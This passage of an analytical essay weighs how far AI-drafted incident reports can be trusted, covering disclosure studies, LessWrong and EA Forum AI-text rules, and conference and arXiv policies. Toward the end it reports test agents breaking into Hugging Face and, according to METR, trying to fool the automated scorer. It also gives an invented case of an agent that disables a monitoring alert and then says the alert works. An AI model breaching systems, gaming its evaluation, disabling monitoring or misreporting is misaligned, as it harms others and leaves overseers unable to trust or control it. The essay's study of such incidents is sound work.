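Schilke and Reimann recommend that organisations with mandatory disclosure also enforce it, so that the people who comply aren't the only ones who lose trust. They also expect this loss of trust to shrink as AI use becomes ordinary, because disclosure would no longer seem unusual. Enforcement is difficult when the evidence is a detector's score. Waiting for AI use to become ordinary may work better, but it does little for someone with an incident to report now.

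### What this implies for incident reports

None of these experiments used AI incident reports or safety findings, so any conclusion about those documents is an inference. A general audience will probably think somewhat less of a reporter who discloses AI drafting. Readers who already suspect AI drafting, as many AI safety researchers now do, may react less badly, and a clear statement that a model only edited or translated the text could even reassure them.

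These experiments give little reason to think that disclosure would reduce trust mainly in false reports. In the dismissal notice experiment, both groups saw the same notice, so flaws in the notice can't explain the lower trust. In the headline experiment, which used true and false headlines, the label hurt both.

A direct test could start from incidents where outside records settle what happened, as Railway's did for the deletion at PocketOS. For each incident, a model would draft one accurate report and one with a false central claim, similar in length and detail. The researchers would then vary only the note attached to each report:

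1. No mention of AI.
2. A line saying that a model drafted the report from the author's notes.
3. The same line, plus which events the author saw in person and where the logs are.
4. A third party's statement that a detector had flagged the report.

The readers should be people who handle such reports, including safety researchers, journalists and officials. The researchers would first tell half of them that many incident reports are now AI-written. If suspicion explains why disclosure reassured the readers of abstracts, disclosure should do less damage in this half. Each reader would estimate how likely it is that the event happened and that the stated cause was right, and would separately rate their trust in the author. The researchers would also record who opened the logs. Hazra and colleagues paid their reviewers a bonus for agreeing with one another, but this experiment could reward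 accuracy because the researchers would know the truth.

The most important result would be the gap between belief in the true reports and belief in the false ones. For example, readers without a disclosure might give the true reports a 70% chance of being true and the false ones 50%. If disclosure lowered these to 55% and 35%, honest reporters would lose 15 points of credibility and the gap would stay at 20 points. If it lowered them to 65% and 30%, the gap would grow to 35 points, which might justify the 5-point loss for honest reporters.

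Such a test would need to be larger than most of those above. If each reader gives one rating, about 75 readers for each note would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as big as the one in the dismissal notice experiment. For an effect half that size, the same chance would require about 300 readers for each note. A change in the gap between ratings of true and false reports would be even harder to detect, though having each reader judge several reports would help.

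## LessWrong and EA Forum rules on AI-written posts

AI safety researchers publish and debate much of their work on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the EA Forum, often before it appears anywhere else. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in the movement see AI as a major risk. Moderators review each newcomer's first post and decide whether and where it appears. Readers' votes ("karma") then largely determine how many people see it. Neither site uses peer reviewers. If moderators reject an incident report because it looks machine-written, some of the people best able to check it may never hear of it.

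### LessWrong's rules from 2025 to 2026

In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposed requiring people to check and improve AI text before posting it as their own, because a comment should never take much less effort to write than to read. LessWrong adopted a similar rule on 24 March 2025. Authors had to vouch for everything they posted and leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand. As a rough guide, they had to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, which would be 18 minutes for a 900-word incident report. They also had to avoid "the stereotypical writing style of an AI assistant".

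That last requirement concerns only how the prose looks, and in practice it mattered most. A moderator can't see how long an author spent or what they checked. In the comments on the 2025 rule, moderators wrote that four or five LLM-written posts arrived each day, and that judging by style helped a great deal because they had only a few minutes for each new user. When they replaced the rule in March 2026, they admitted in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* that it had amounted to a ban on AI use, enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones.

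One of them, Raemon, giving his personal view of the site's aims, wrote, "It's not enough for a given piece to be true." It also had to be reliably true without taking up much of the moderators' attention, and he guessed that AI content would have to match the better half, or even the best quarter, of what users already posted. This is a reasonable way to ration the time of a few volunteers or employees, but a rejection under such a rule is very little evidence about whether a particular report is accurate.

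The March 2026 rule defines "LLM output" by how someone produced the text:

| Counts as LLM output | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Text that a model wrote entirely | Text that a person wrote and a model lightly edited |
| Text that a person wrote and a model substantially edited | Text that a person wrote, using facts or arguments found with a model's help |
| Text that a model wrote and a person edited | Code |

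Authors must put LLM output in a block labelled with the model's name, or in a collapsible section that contains nothing else. Software rejects a post if the text outside these blocks and sections scores above a threshold on an AI-text detector. The moderators extended this check to established users and lowered the threshold, without giving the figure. The announcement defines "substantially" as "We'll know it when we see it." One moderator explained that changing a few scattered sentences is light editing, while rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs is heavy.

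The exemption for facts found with a model's help lets an engineer who has no idea why an agent deleted some files ask a model, put its theory into her own words, and post it without a label. An engineer who watched the incident but had a model write it up needs a label, even though a reader trying to find out what happened would rather be warned about the first report. One commenter argued that knowing which facts came from a model mattered "way more" than knowing who had worded them. Others cited a post on solar storms that the moderators had featured and whose author had used a model for research. An expert had since judged its plasma physics "mostly wrong". A moderator accepted that the post probably contained more errors than he would have wanted, but thought most of the complaints about the AI research were misdirected.

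By 31 October 2026 the moderators had made two additions to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. The first almost completely bans AI text from first-time users. The second allows people who are not fluent in English to write in their own language and have a model translate it word for word, with no rewriting or embellishment. The moderators say the result usually reads acceptably and does not set off their detectors.

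In 2025 the moderators refused to make any exception for second-language writers. A commenter who had scored above 90 on the TOEFL objected that the ideas in their posts were entirely their own, but that they needed a model to check their English and couldn't guarantee that the result wouldn't look AI-written. The moderators replied that a good reason for using a model doesn't improve the text, and that they had no time to investigate who had a good reason. Word-for-word translation avoids most of that investigation because the moderators can check whether the text itself passes.

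### The testimony argument as a forum rule

The announcement bases the rule largely on *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, which argues partly from the premise that LLM text (as of 2025) has no thinking behind it. The moderator who wrote the announcement did not need that premise, because he thought it was enough that the named author did not produce the text. He compared this to plagiarism, which misleads readers about what the author thinks as well as taking credit from someone else. His argument is stronger because it would still hold if language models had beliefs of their own.

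An author who vouches for every line is a harder case. The essay argues that such a person doesn't need a model. If the text contains something surprising that the author hasn't investigated, they shouldn't post it, and if they have investigated it, they could write something better themselves. If nothing in it is surprising, there is little reason to post it. That is fair advice for essayists, but it doesn't work for many witnesses, who may know exactly what an agent did, and in what order, but write poor English.

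The essay also gives a better test of whether an author has vouched for a text, which is whether they would have changed it on finding a mistake. If they wouldn't have, thinking about the text doesn't make it more reliable. An author who checks each sentence against the log, ready to delete any that don't match, passes this test even if they delete nothing, but an author who just reads the text through and approves it does not.

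Neel Nanda's proposed declaration, that he stood by a piece as much as if he had written it, doesn't show which of these an author did, since anyone can copy it. A moderator replied that new users submit poor AI text with such declarations every day, and another said that well-regarded users also misjudged their own cases. One commenter was confident in his AI-edited posts and later decided he had been wrong. He dictated them and had Claude tidy the transcripts, and two-thirds of the way through a long series he said he had noticed no points added or lost. He later said that the transcripts were "basically useless" and that he was rewriting everything by hand. He mostly blamed his own dictation, which had not explained enough for other readers, so Claude may not have added anything false.

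A comment under the essay compares two imaginary posts to suggest which kinds of writing most need a human author. One is a 2,000-digit number that anyone can verify is a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture in number theory. The other is a collection of veterans' accounts of abuses in the Vietnam War. If a model turned out to have written both, the number would keep its value, but the veterans' accounts would be worthless.

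An incident report usually contains both kinds of statement. The hosting company can confirm that an agent sent a certain command at 14:05, but "I had told it not to touch the live database" may depend entirely on the witness. It makes sense for witnesses to write sentences of the second kind themselves, or at least to keep their original wording. A user named Buck had redrafted a post with Claude, and the same commenter had worried about its first-person remarks, including one about his teenage years online. Buck then published his draft from before Claude's changes, which contained the same remarks word for word. An earlier draft can show that the model did not make up a statement, though not that the statement is true.

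LessWrong accepts one kind of text that no human vouches for. Under a section of its 2025 rule that is still in force, an AI agent may post without a human collaborator if it has information that is not widely known and a considered belief that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects. This applies even if someone wants the information kept secret. An agent reporting that its developer had concealed a dangerous incident would seem to qualify. The moderators evidently think some information is important enough to consider without human testimony, though they would have to judge it by whatever could be checked.

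### Neel Nanda's objection

In the comments on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, Nanda, who often dictates his drafts for Gemini to write up, listed four of his widely read posts on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A model had helped substantially with all four. As he understood the rule, he would have had to label each one as LLM output, and he said that in practice he would have broken the rule or published on his own blog instead. He mainly objected that one label covered very different amounts of human work and that, to him, it meant "this is LLM slop which you should ignore". He would have preferred a choice of tags showing how much the model had done.

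The moderators replied that he had little to worry about. One said he had not considered tidying up dictation when thinking about the policy, and that an author who edited only lightly afterwards needed no block. Another said that all four posts scored 0.0 on the site's detector. Nanda suggested changing the wording to "text written or dictated by a human", which a moderator thought reasonable. The moderators did not like graded tags. A reader who sees "I was surprised by X" in a post tagged as half AI-written still cannot tell whether anyone was surprised. Authors who had used a model more heavily but stood behind the result could message the moderators before publishing to ask permission to leave out the blocks.

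This solved Nanda's problem, but it also showed that the forum was applying a different test from its written one. The definition of LLM output depends on how the text was produced, while the detector's score and the moderators' judgment depend on how it reads. A score of 0.0 might mean that the words were still essentially Nanda's, in which case the definition was too broad, or that the detector had missed the model's contribution. Nanda gives Gemini samples of his past writing, and Pangram misses more AI text when a model has samples of the author's writing to imitate. A hoaxer could use the same method and would have a fair chance of passing without a label.

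The moderators made the blocks that label AI text deliberately subtle, with little more than a different typeface and a line naming the model, because they wanted authors to feel free to use them. Several readers couldn't tell where the AI text in the announcement began or ended, and one who follows the site through a feed reader couldn't see the blocks at all. Others planned to treat the blocks as a reason to stop reading. One commenter was happy for authors to use them with little hesitation, "because then I'll know who to ignore".

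### The EA Forum's move to automatic labels

The EA Forum at first left it to authors to disclose AI use. In February 2026, Fairless (2026) called on the forum to adopt strong disclosure norms in *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure*, and disclosed in an opening note that Claude and Grammarly had lightly copy-edited the post. On 7 May, the forum began requiring authors to disclose AI writing at the top of a post. In *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, Tremlett and Francis (2026) explain that the moderators rejected a ban because some writers find models very helpful and some readers don't mind the results. The moderators also decided against leaving everything to votes, because too many AI-written posts looked worth reading but turned out to contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas.

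The rule was partly meant to discourage AI drafting. Owen Cotton-Barratt commented that a notice at the top implied readers needed a warning, and Tremlett agreed that he had wanted to make it "slightly costlier" to use AI for a final draft. Cotton-Barratt worried that authors might choose a worse way of writing just to avoid the notice, but Tremlett expected this to be rare.

Disclosure failed in two ways within eight weeks. Some authors added unnecessary notices when they had used no AI or had used it only for research. Others posted low-effort AI text under a notice claiming that they had substantially edited and endorsed it. The second problem is much worse for readers, because the people with the least right to vouch for their text did so at the top of the page.

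On 3 July the moderators dropped the requirement. The forum now runs every new post through Pangram and gives it one of four results:

1. No label
2. "Partly AI-written"
3. "Mostly AI-written"
4. "~Entirely AI Written"

The moderators use these broad bands to avoid depending on exact scores, and they set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors can see their label in advance by saving a draft and waiting a few seconds. Anyone who disagrees with a label can email the moderators or report their own post with an explanation, but the policy doesn't describe what evidence would change the moderators' minds. The forum does not scan comments or "quick takes", its format for short posts.

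Tremlett and Francis call Pangram "remarkably accurate", based on the weeks when moderators used it privately to decide who should have disclosed AI use. Like LessWrong's moderators, they usually had no independent way to know who had written a post, so this is weaker evidence than controlled tests of the detector. At the time of the change, they also thought that fully AI-written posts were "overwhelmingly likely" to be low in quality or off topic. Moderators move such posts off the Frontpage, where most readers would find them, to the author's personal blog on the site. A label does not automatically cause this move, but it is unlikely to help a post stay on the Frontpage.

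Two users disagreed about what the rule was for. Brad West objected that it missed people who repeated a model's faulty research in their own words, and caught people who had carefully checked everything a model wrote for them. Nick Laing replied that votes could deal with bad research, whoever did it. He wanted to know whether he was talking to a person, and said he probably wouldn't read a post if a model had written half of it. The labels suit Laing's purpose fairly well, if Pangram is accurate. They don't resolve West's objection, and a reader who takes "Mostly AI-written" to mean "probably untrue" is misreading them, because they were not designed to measure whether a post is true.

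The page that the EA Forum was serving on 2 November 2026 still carried the July version.

### A translated incident report on both forums

Suppose an engineer in Brazil, who has never posted on either site, sees her company's AI agent switch off a monitoring alert so that its own job can finish. The agent then tells her that the alert is working. She writes 900 words about it in Portuguese, has a model translate them, and attaches the agent's log. All of it is true. (The engineer and the incident are invented.)

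On LessWrong, her chances depend on how she translates. A word-for-word translation follows the forum's advice, apparently needs no labelled block, and will probably pass the detector. But the forum nearly bans AI text from first-time users like her, and the policy does not explain how that fits with its advice on translation. If she asks for natural English instead, the model will rewrite many sentences in a row, and that text belongs in a labelled block. The moderators warn that a new user's post made up mostly of such blocks is "pretty unlikely" to get approved. Without the block, the detector may reject it.

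The agent's log also counts as LLM output, because a model wrote the reasoning and messages in it. If she pastes the log into the body of the post, it could push the detector's score over the threshold, even though it is her best evidence. The detector should skip the log if she puts it in a block or a collapsible section, but she may not know this.

The EA Forum would publish the report whatever its Pangram score, with a label based on that score. The label is hard to predict because Pangram doesn't claim that its detector handles AI translations. If it were "Mostly AI-written", she would have weak grounds for an appeal, since a model did choose most of the English words. She could still add a line at the top saying that she wrote the report in Portuguese. The commenter titotal had recommended disclosure because readers who notice AI prose and see no explanation tend to assume that it is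 spam.

| What someone submits | LessWrong | EA Forum |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's report in her own imperfect English | Ordinary review for a new user | Ordinary review, probably no label |
| A word-for-word translation | Probably passes the detector, but the rule for new users is unclear | Published, label uncertain |
| A translation into polished English | Needs a block, and approval is unlikely | Published, probably with a label, and perhaps moved off the Frontpage |
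| A hoax that someone typed by hand | Ordinary review for a new user | Ordinary review, probably no label |

Neither detector would flag the hoax. A moderator might, but neither forum's AI rules call for comparing an attached log with the story.

The forums' rules also affect how many people would read the true report. Suppose that 1,000 people on each site would read it without a label, and that 20 of them would know enough to examine the log properly. If LessWrong rejects the post, none of those 20 will see it there unless she tries again. If a label on the EA Forum puts off half the readers, ten of the 20 would still read it, and if it puts off nine in ten, two would. One competent person who examines the log and publishes the result can change what everyone else believes, so a label is likely to do a true report much less harm than a rejection. This holds only while the post stays on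 the Frontpage, because on a personal blog the number of qualified readers might also fall to zero.

On either site, she would probably be safest writing a short account in her own English, mistakes included, and putting the Portuguese original and the log in collapsible sections underneath. Another EA Forum commenter, David T, said he would rather read a non-native speaker's own thoughts with a few grammatical errors than have a model mix in ideas that weren't theirs. Including the Portuguese original would let anyone who reads the language compare the two versions, and she would have the full account ready when people asked questions.

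## Disclosure rules at conferences and preprint servers

Much AI safety research appears on arXiv, a free server for preprints (papers that researchers make public without waiting for peer review). Many of these papers then go to NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the three main machine learning conferences. These conferences increasingly ask how much of the research comes from a model, whereas LessWrong and the EA Forum mostly regulate how much of the wording does. The role of a model in the research is closer to what a reader of an incident report needs to know.

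Conferences and preprint servers are not meant to establish whether a reported incident happened. The ROME story appeared in a preprint about training methods, where no reviewer had to examine it. Conference reviewers would probably have focused on the training methods.

### What each venue requires

In its *Main Track Handbook*, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to describe any AI use that is an important, original or non-standard part of their method. They needn't mention grammar suggestions, editing or basic help with code. ICML's 2026 call for papers only encourages authors to explain notable uses. ArXiv requires authors to report any "significant use" of text-generating AI, according to the rule quoted in *Policies on Generative AI for Scholarly Writing*.

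The most detailed rule is in ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, which applies to the 2027 conference. It requires authors to disclose a model's help with 12 kinds of work, and recommends disclosing it for a longer list.

| Venue | What authors must disclose | Where | Can an AI be an author? | Possible penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Important or unusual uses in the method | The description of the experiments | No | For ethics violations, loss of publication status, a report to the authors' institutions, or sanctions at later conferences |
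| ICML 2026 | Nothing, though it encourages disclosure | Not specified | No | For misconduct, rejection or other sanctions, and the conference may share offenders' names |
| ICLR 2027 | Help with listed tasks, such as generating data, translating or interpreting results | A compulsory section of the paper, with some of it repeated on the submission form | The 2026 rules required a human author | Rejection without review for a substantial falsehood or plagiarism |
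| arXiv | Any significant use | In the paper | No | A one-year ban for clearly unchecked AI output |

All four hold the human authors responsible for the whole paper, including anything a model wrote. arXiv ruled out AI authors in 2023 because a program can't take responsibility for a paper or agree to the server's terms (UKSG, 2023). ICLR's 2026 rules require a human author "for accountability" even when a model produces an entire piece of research. These rules preserve one benefit of testimony, since there is always somebody to question. But people can take responsibility for a paper without having seen anything it describes, so a signature on an incident report doesn't show that the signer witnessed the incident.

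ICLR requires authors to disclose using AI to interpret results, so an engineer who restated a model's theory of an incident in her own words would have to disclose that in an ICLR paper, but not in a LessWrong post. More oddly, ICLR requires authors to disclose AI translation but only recommends disclosing that AI drafted parts of a paper, so a researcher who wrote a whole paper in Portuguese and had a model translate it has a stricter duty to disclose than one who had a model write the introduction.

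The NeurIPS position paper track, which publishes arguments about the field, does regulate wording. In 2026 it required authors to write their papers substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The chairs made this rule because, according to the post *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026), AI text is often slick but can depart from what the authors meant. According to a copy of the post, the chairs rejected 178 papers without review. NeurIPS reported that they asked for evidence of substantial human work on another 123, or 12.7% of submissions. That implies about 970 submissions, so the chairs rejected or questioned nearly a third of them.

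Asking for evidence is fairer than rejecting a paper on suspicion, because an honest author may have drafts or notes to show. The rule also suits position papers better than incident reports, because a position paper mainly presents its author's views, while an incident report mainly describes events.

### What researchers expect and what papers disclose

*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, August 2026) compares the disclosures that computer scientists want with the ones that papers contain. Of the 65 leading conferences whose policies it covers, only 35 had rules on disclosing AI use, and 29 of those borrowed heavily from four professional societies. None of the four societies tells authors which details to include.

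The researchers then surveyed 109 computer scientists about 21 research tasks, from proposing hypotheses to formatting references. Participants rated how necessary disclosure was for each task, from 1 (not needed) to 5 (always necessary). They rated each task three times: with no information about the author's role, with the author doing most of the work and checking the AI closely, and with the AI doing most of the work under loose supervision. The overall average was 2.95. Loose supervision raised ratings by 0.49 points and close supervision lowered them by 0.44, though opinions varied a great deal.

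Finally, they used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to find and classify the disclosure statements in 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 3,216 accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. It found 12,577 statements at ICLR (64% of papers) and 1,290 at EMNLP (40%). In a check on 100 papers, it made no errors identifying the statements but was a little less accurate at classifying the tasks they mentioned.

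| Task | Rated need to disclose | ICLR 2026 statements mentioning it | EMNLP 2025 statements mentioning it | Status at ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% | Required |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% | Required |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% | Recommended |
| Editing for readability | Just under 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% | Recommended |

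Mohapatra and Pruthi call this a large disconnect, because authors most often disclose the uses that readers care least about. The percentages don't show that authors are hiding other uses, because measuring concealment would require knowing how they actually used models. If models generated data for only 3% of the ICLR papers with statements, for example, the 2.1% that disclosed it would be most of them. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that editing may dominate the statements because it is the most common and accepted use.

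The evidence about the content of the statements is stronger. Of the survey participants, 71% expected authors to take explicit responsibility for AI-assisted work, but only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP statements did. Participants also wanted to know how people had overseen the AI (62%). Almost half of the ICLR statements instead listed tasks for which the authors had not used AI, the detail participants considered least necessary. The participants were volunteers who probably already had opinions about disclosure, so researchers in general may expect less.

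A thorough disclosure statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. It included a declaration of responsibility and an assurance that the model had played no part in the ideas, methods or analysis. The papers did not share authors, although the researchers first suspected that they did. The detector Pangram classified the statement as AI-generated. Some of the 95 assurances may well be true, but a reader can't learn much about any one paper from a statement that also appears in 94 others.

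ICLR's new policy includes a sample disclosure that matches the study's proposed template almost word for word, so similar statements will soon be normal. Authors must list the tasks they used AI for and those they did not, among the tasks for which disclosure is compulsory. Participants saw little need to list the tasks done without AI, but doing so could help with enforcement. An author who leaves out a use of AI can say they forgot, but writing "we have not used generative AI tools for interpreting results" makes a claim that may turn out to be false.

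According to the study, translation might deserve disclosure because a model can introduce subtle errors. But Mohapatra and Pruthi warn that disclosing it may reveal to reviewers that a paper's authors aren't native English speakers, and they suggest hiding the disclosure until the review is over. ICLR requires the disclosure in the paper itself, so reviewers see it.

### Action over invented references

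Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist. These citations are among the easiest AI errors to prove, since anyone can search for the title. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv and three other collections. By a conservative estimate, 146,932 of the references from 2025 were invented. They were spread thinly across many papers, and moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

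The audit also found that invented references were especially common in papers whose language suggested AI-assisted writing. AI-like prose is therefore some evidence of at least one kind of false statement, and a good reason to look up a paper's citations. The finding covers only reference lists, so it leaves open whether the experiments in those papers are any less reliable than those in other papers.

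ICLR's 2026 procedure for catching fabricated references is a responsible way to use an unreliable detector. Software extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. It made many mistakes, such as flagging real papers whose foreign titles the authors had translated into English. Area chairs, who oversee groups of papers, therefore checked the flagged references, and the program chairs checked them again, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper confirmed to contain a fabricated reference and let authors appeal.

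ICLR 2026 rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions (4%) for procedural and content violations of all kinds. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) attributes the unusually high rate partly to invented references but does not count those cases separately. The conference also ran AI-text detection on every submission and passed high scores to area chairs rather than rejecting papers automatically.

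ICML rejected about 500 submissions in March 2026 because reviewers linked to them had used AI in their reviews under a policy that banned it, according to *AI's latest casualty*. The penalty may deter careless reviewing, but the rejections are not evidence against the papers, since the reason for them was unrelated to how the papers were written.

ArXiv's penalty is harsher. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computing section, announced a one-year ban for every listed author of a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody had checked a model's output. After the ban, arXiv will take their new papers only if they have been accepted elsewhere, according to Economist Writing Every Day. The evidence can include invented references or remarks the model left behind, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). A detector's score for a passage like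 the one about ROME would be much weaker evidence. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it, according to the headline of Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*.

Dietterich's justification was that after such an error "we can't trust anything in the paper". Others think an invented reference doesn't necessarily discredit a paper's findings. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) attacks this view with its sarcastic title. One commenter on the post wanted any paper with AI-like errors rejected outright, but said he would allow people writing in a second language to use AI if they checked the result carefully.

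Dietterich is right that citing a nonexistent paper makes an author less credible. Someone who didn't check whether a cited paper exists may not have checked the numbers in a table either, so readers who have only the author's word for those numbers should trust them less. But the error doesn't make the results false. If the researchers released their code and data, other people can still rerun the experiment, and errors in the bibliography won't affect the result.

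How much the error matters also depends on what the reference supports. An invented citation in a paragraph about earlier work may be unrelated to the main result. In an incident report, citing a nonexistent log entry or documentation page would usually undermine the central claim, as the nonexistent function did in the fake report to curl.

A reference list with no invented papers is becoming less reassuring. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from specialised academic search tools and found that these tools almost never invent papers, because they retrieve real ones and use ordinary code to verify each citation. They can still cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support. Jer Crane made a similar mistake about PocketOS when he quoted Railway's real documentation as evidence that his backups were gone, and checking that his sources existed would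 not have caught it.

### STOC 2027 and the author's understanding

Several venues now limit how much each person can submit. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 40,363 papers in September 2026, nearly twice as many as in September 2024. Since 1 October, a researcher may submit only two papers a month and have no more than three under consideration at once (Gault, 2026). ArXiv still received 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), although the daily average rose by less than 1% from September.

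Such caps at least treat human and AI prose alike. In an earlier rule, arXiv tried to reduce the number of AI-written papers by excluding all unpublished reviews of computer science research. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) found that review papers were more likely than other papers to be LLM-generated, but that LLM-generated papers of other kinds were almost six times as numerous as LLM-generated reviews. The rule could also remove half the papers in arXiv's Computers and Society category, including reviews that people wrote themselves.

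The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the 2027 rules, authors and reviewers may use AI, but each person can submit at most five papers, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work.

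ICLR also makes authors' names public, even on rejected papers, but only after making its decisions. Its chairs argue in *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* that anyone who asks others to spend time reviewing a paper should be willing to be associated with it whatever the outcome.

A video suits mathematics because a proof doesn't depend on its author's honesty. Reviewers can check the argument themselves, and the video helps show whether the author could defend it. An incident report depends much more on its author's honesty, so it is a mistake to test only the author's understanding. A hoaxer understands his own story perfectly, while an honest witness may have no better answer than "I don't know" when asked why an agent deleted a database.

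A better test for an incident report would be a short live interview about how the author knows each important fact. The interviewer could ask what the author saw in person, what came from a log, what a model suggested, and who else was there. Crane did not mention in his post whether Cursor's Plan Mode was on or whether staging and production shared a volume, and a few minutes of these questions might have established both. Someone who had let a model work out the cause would probably struggle to explain the evidence for it. A witness who had used a model only to translate her account could answer in her own language through an interpreter.

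The interview should be live because an author could read a model's script in a recorded video. Some of the people who sent junk reports to curl did something similar when they pasted the maintainers' questions into a chatbot. A live interview would still miss sincere mistakes. Benj Edwards believed that the quotations in his Ars Technica article were real, so he could have answered questions about it confidently. A well-prepared liar could also pass, but would have to give names, times and systems that somebody could check. An interview is therefore better at producing details to check than at settling whether the event happened, but it still does more than a rule about wording can.

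Incident reporters could borrow a rule for ICLR's 2027 reviewers that takes little effort to follow. Reviewers must file an initial self-report without AI, and ICLR treats a substantial mismatch between that and the final review as misrepresentation. A witness to an incident could likewise file a few rough sentences before using a model, then explain any claim that appeared only in the later version. Some differences would be innocent, because people learn more as they investigate.

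STOC's use of public names would be harder to copy for incident reports. Theorists want credit for their proofs, but an employee who reports that her company concealed an incident may lose her job if she is named. An interviewer could know who she is and keep her name private, but readers would have to trust the interviewer to have asked the right questions.

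## Outside records and proofs of origin

Nobody outside Alibaba could check its report of an agent mining cryptocurrency. In July 2026, two more serious incidents left records with several organisations. In one, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. In the other, agents being tested at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) targeted real people and organisations on the open internet. Readers could therefore judge much of what happened without knowing who or what had worded the reports.

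### Two companies with matching records

Hugging Face reported its break-in before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to "an autonomous AI agent system" and says the company does not know which model powered it. Hugging Face had also reported the break-in to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

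On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. According to OpenAI's August technical report, its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

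The companies' records are very strong corroboration because they were collected separately, before either company knew the other was involved, and contain the same details. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off powerful new tools. That is hard to believe of this incident, since Hugging Face told its customers about the break-in five days before OpenAI admitted anything.

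Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline of the attack. Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company rebuilt them from agent logs it had recovered from an outside machine, then compared them with its own platform logs. On 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report, the evaluation group METR published a separate study, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

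| Organisation | Records it had | What they established | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its platform logs and the recovered agent logs | The break-in, its timing and the data the agents reached | Which model was responsible, until OpenAI came forward |
| OpenAI | Its test systems, security alerts and the agents' stored files | That its own agents did it, during a test of hacking ability | Whether it handled earlier warnings properly |
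| METR | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files, all from OpenAI | That about 700 agents took part and coordinated with each other | Anything outside the agreed dates and questions |

The organisations agree on the event but differ slightly on the motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their test, a sensible guess because the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets that seemed connected with such tests. METR could read the agents' reasoning text and concluded that most were trying to find out how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it. It had a model classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified about 60% as mainly after the scorer and roughly 30% as after solutions or other agents' attempts. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully and thought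 the two motives were often hard to separate.

### How far METR could check OpenAI

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. In return, they could describe the terms of the work and say whether the cuts mattered. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

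OpenAI also set the period under study. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it ran from 7 to 13 July. The formal scope began on 26 June, but almost everything METR read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded agents' misbehaviour during training that May, their later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and investigation.

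Readers therefore depend mostly on OpenAI to judge whether it should have acted sooner. Its report is fairly damaging on this point. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, responders traced the activity to the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A company is unlikely to invent such an admission, though it could leave out something worse.

METR's most useful check tested whether it had all the records. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took random messages from a board the agents had used to communicate and looked for the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the attack, it could trace only three to agents whose transcripts it had. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.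 It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. The agents in the enlarged set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

If METR had accepted the first set, it would have had genuine records of less than half of the attack. It found the gap because the messages and the transcripts recorded the same events separately.

### The argument over "rogue" agents

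The computer scientist Cal Newport accepted in late July that the break-in had happened. He objected to the news coverage, arguing that the agents had done what a hacking test requires and that the real fault was OpenAI's "sloppiness". He cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had received warnings about a "breakaway hacking incident".

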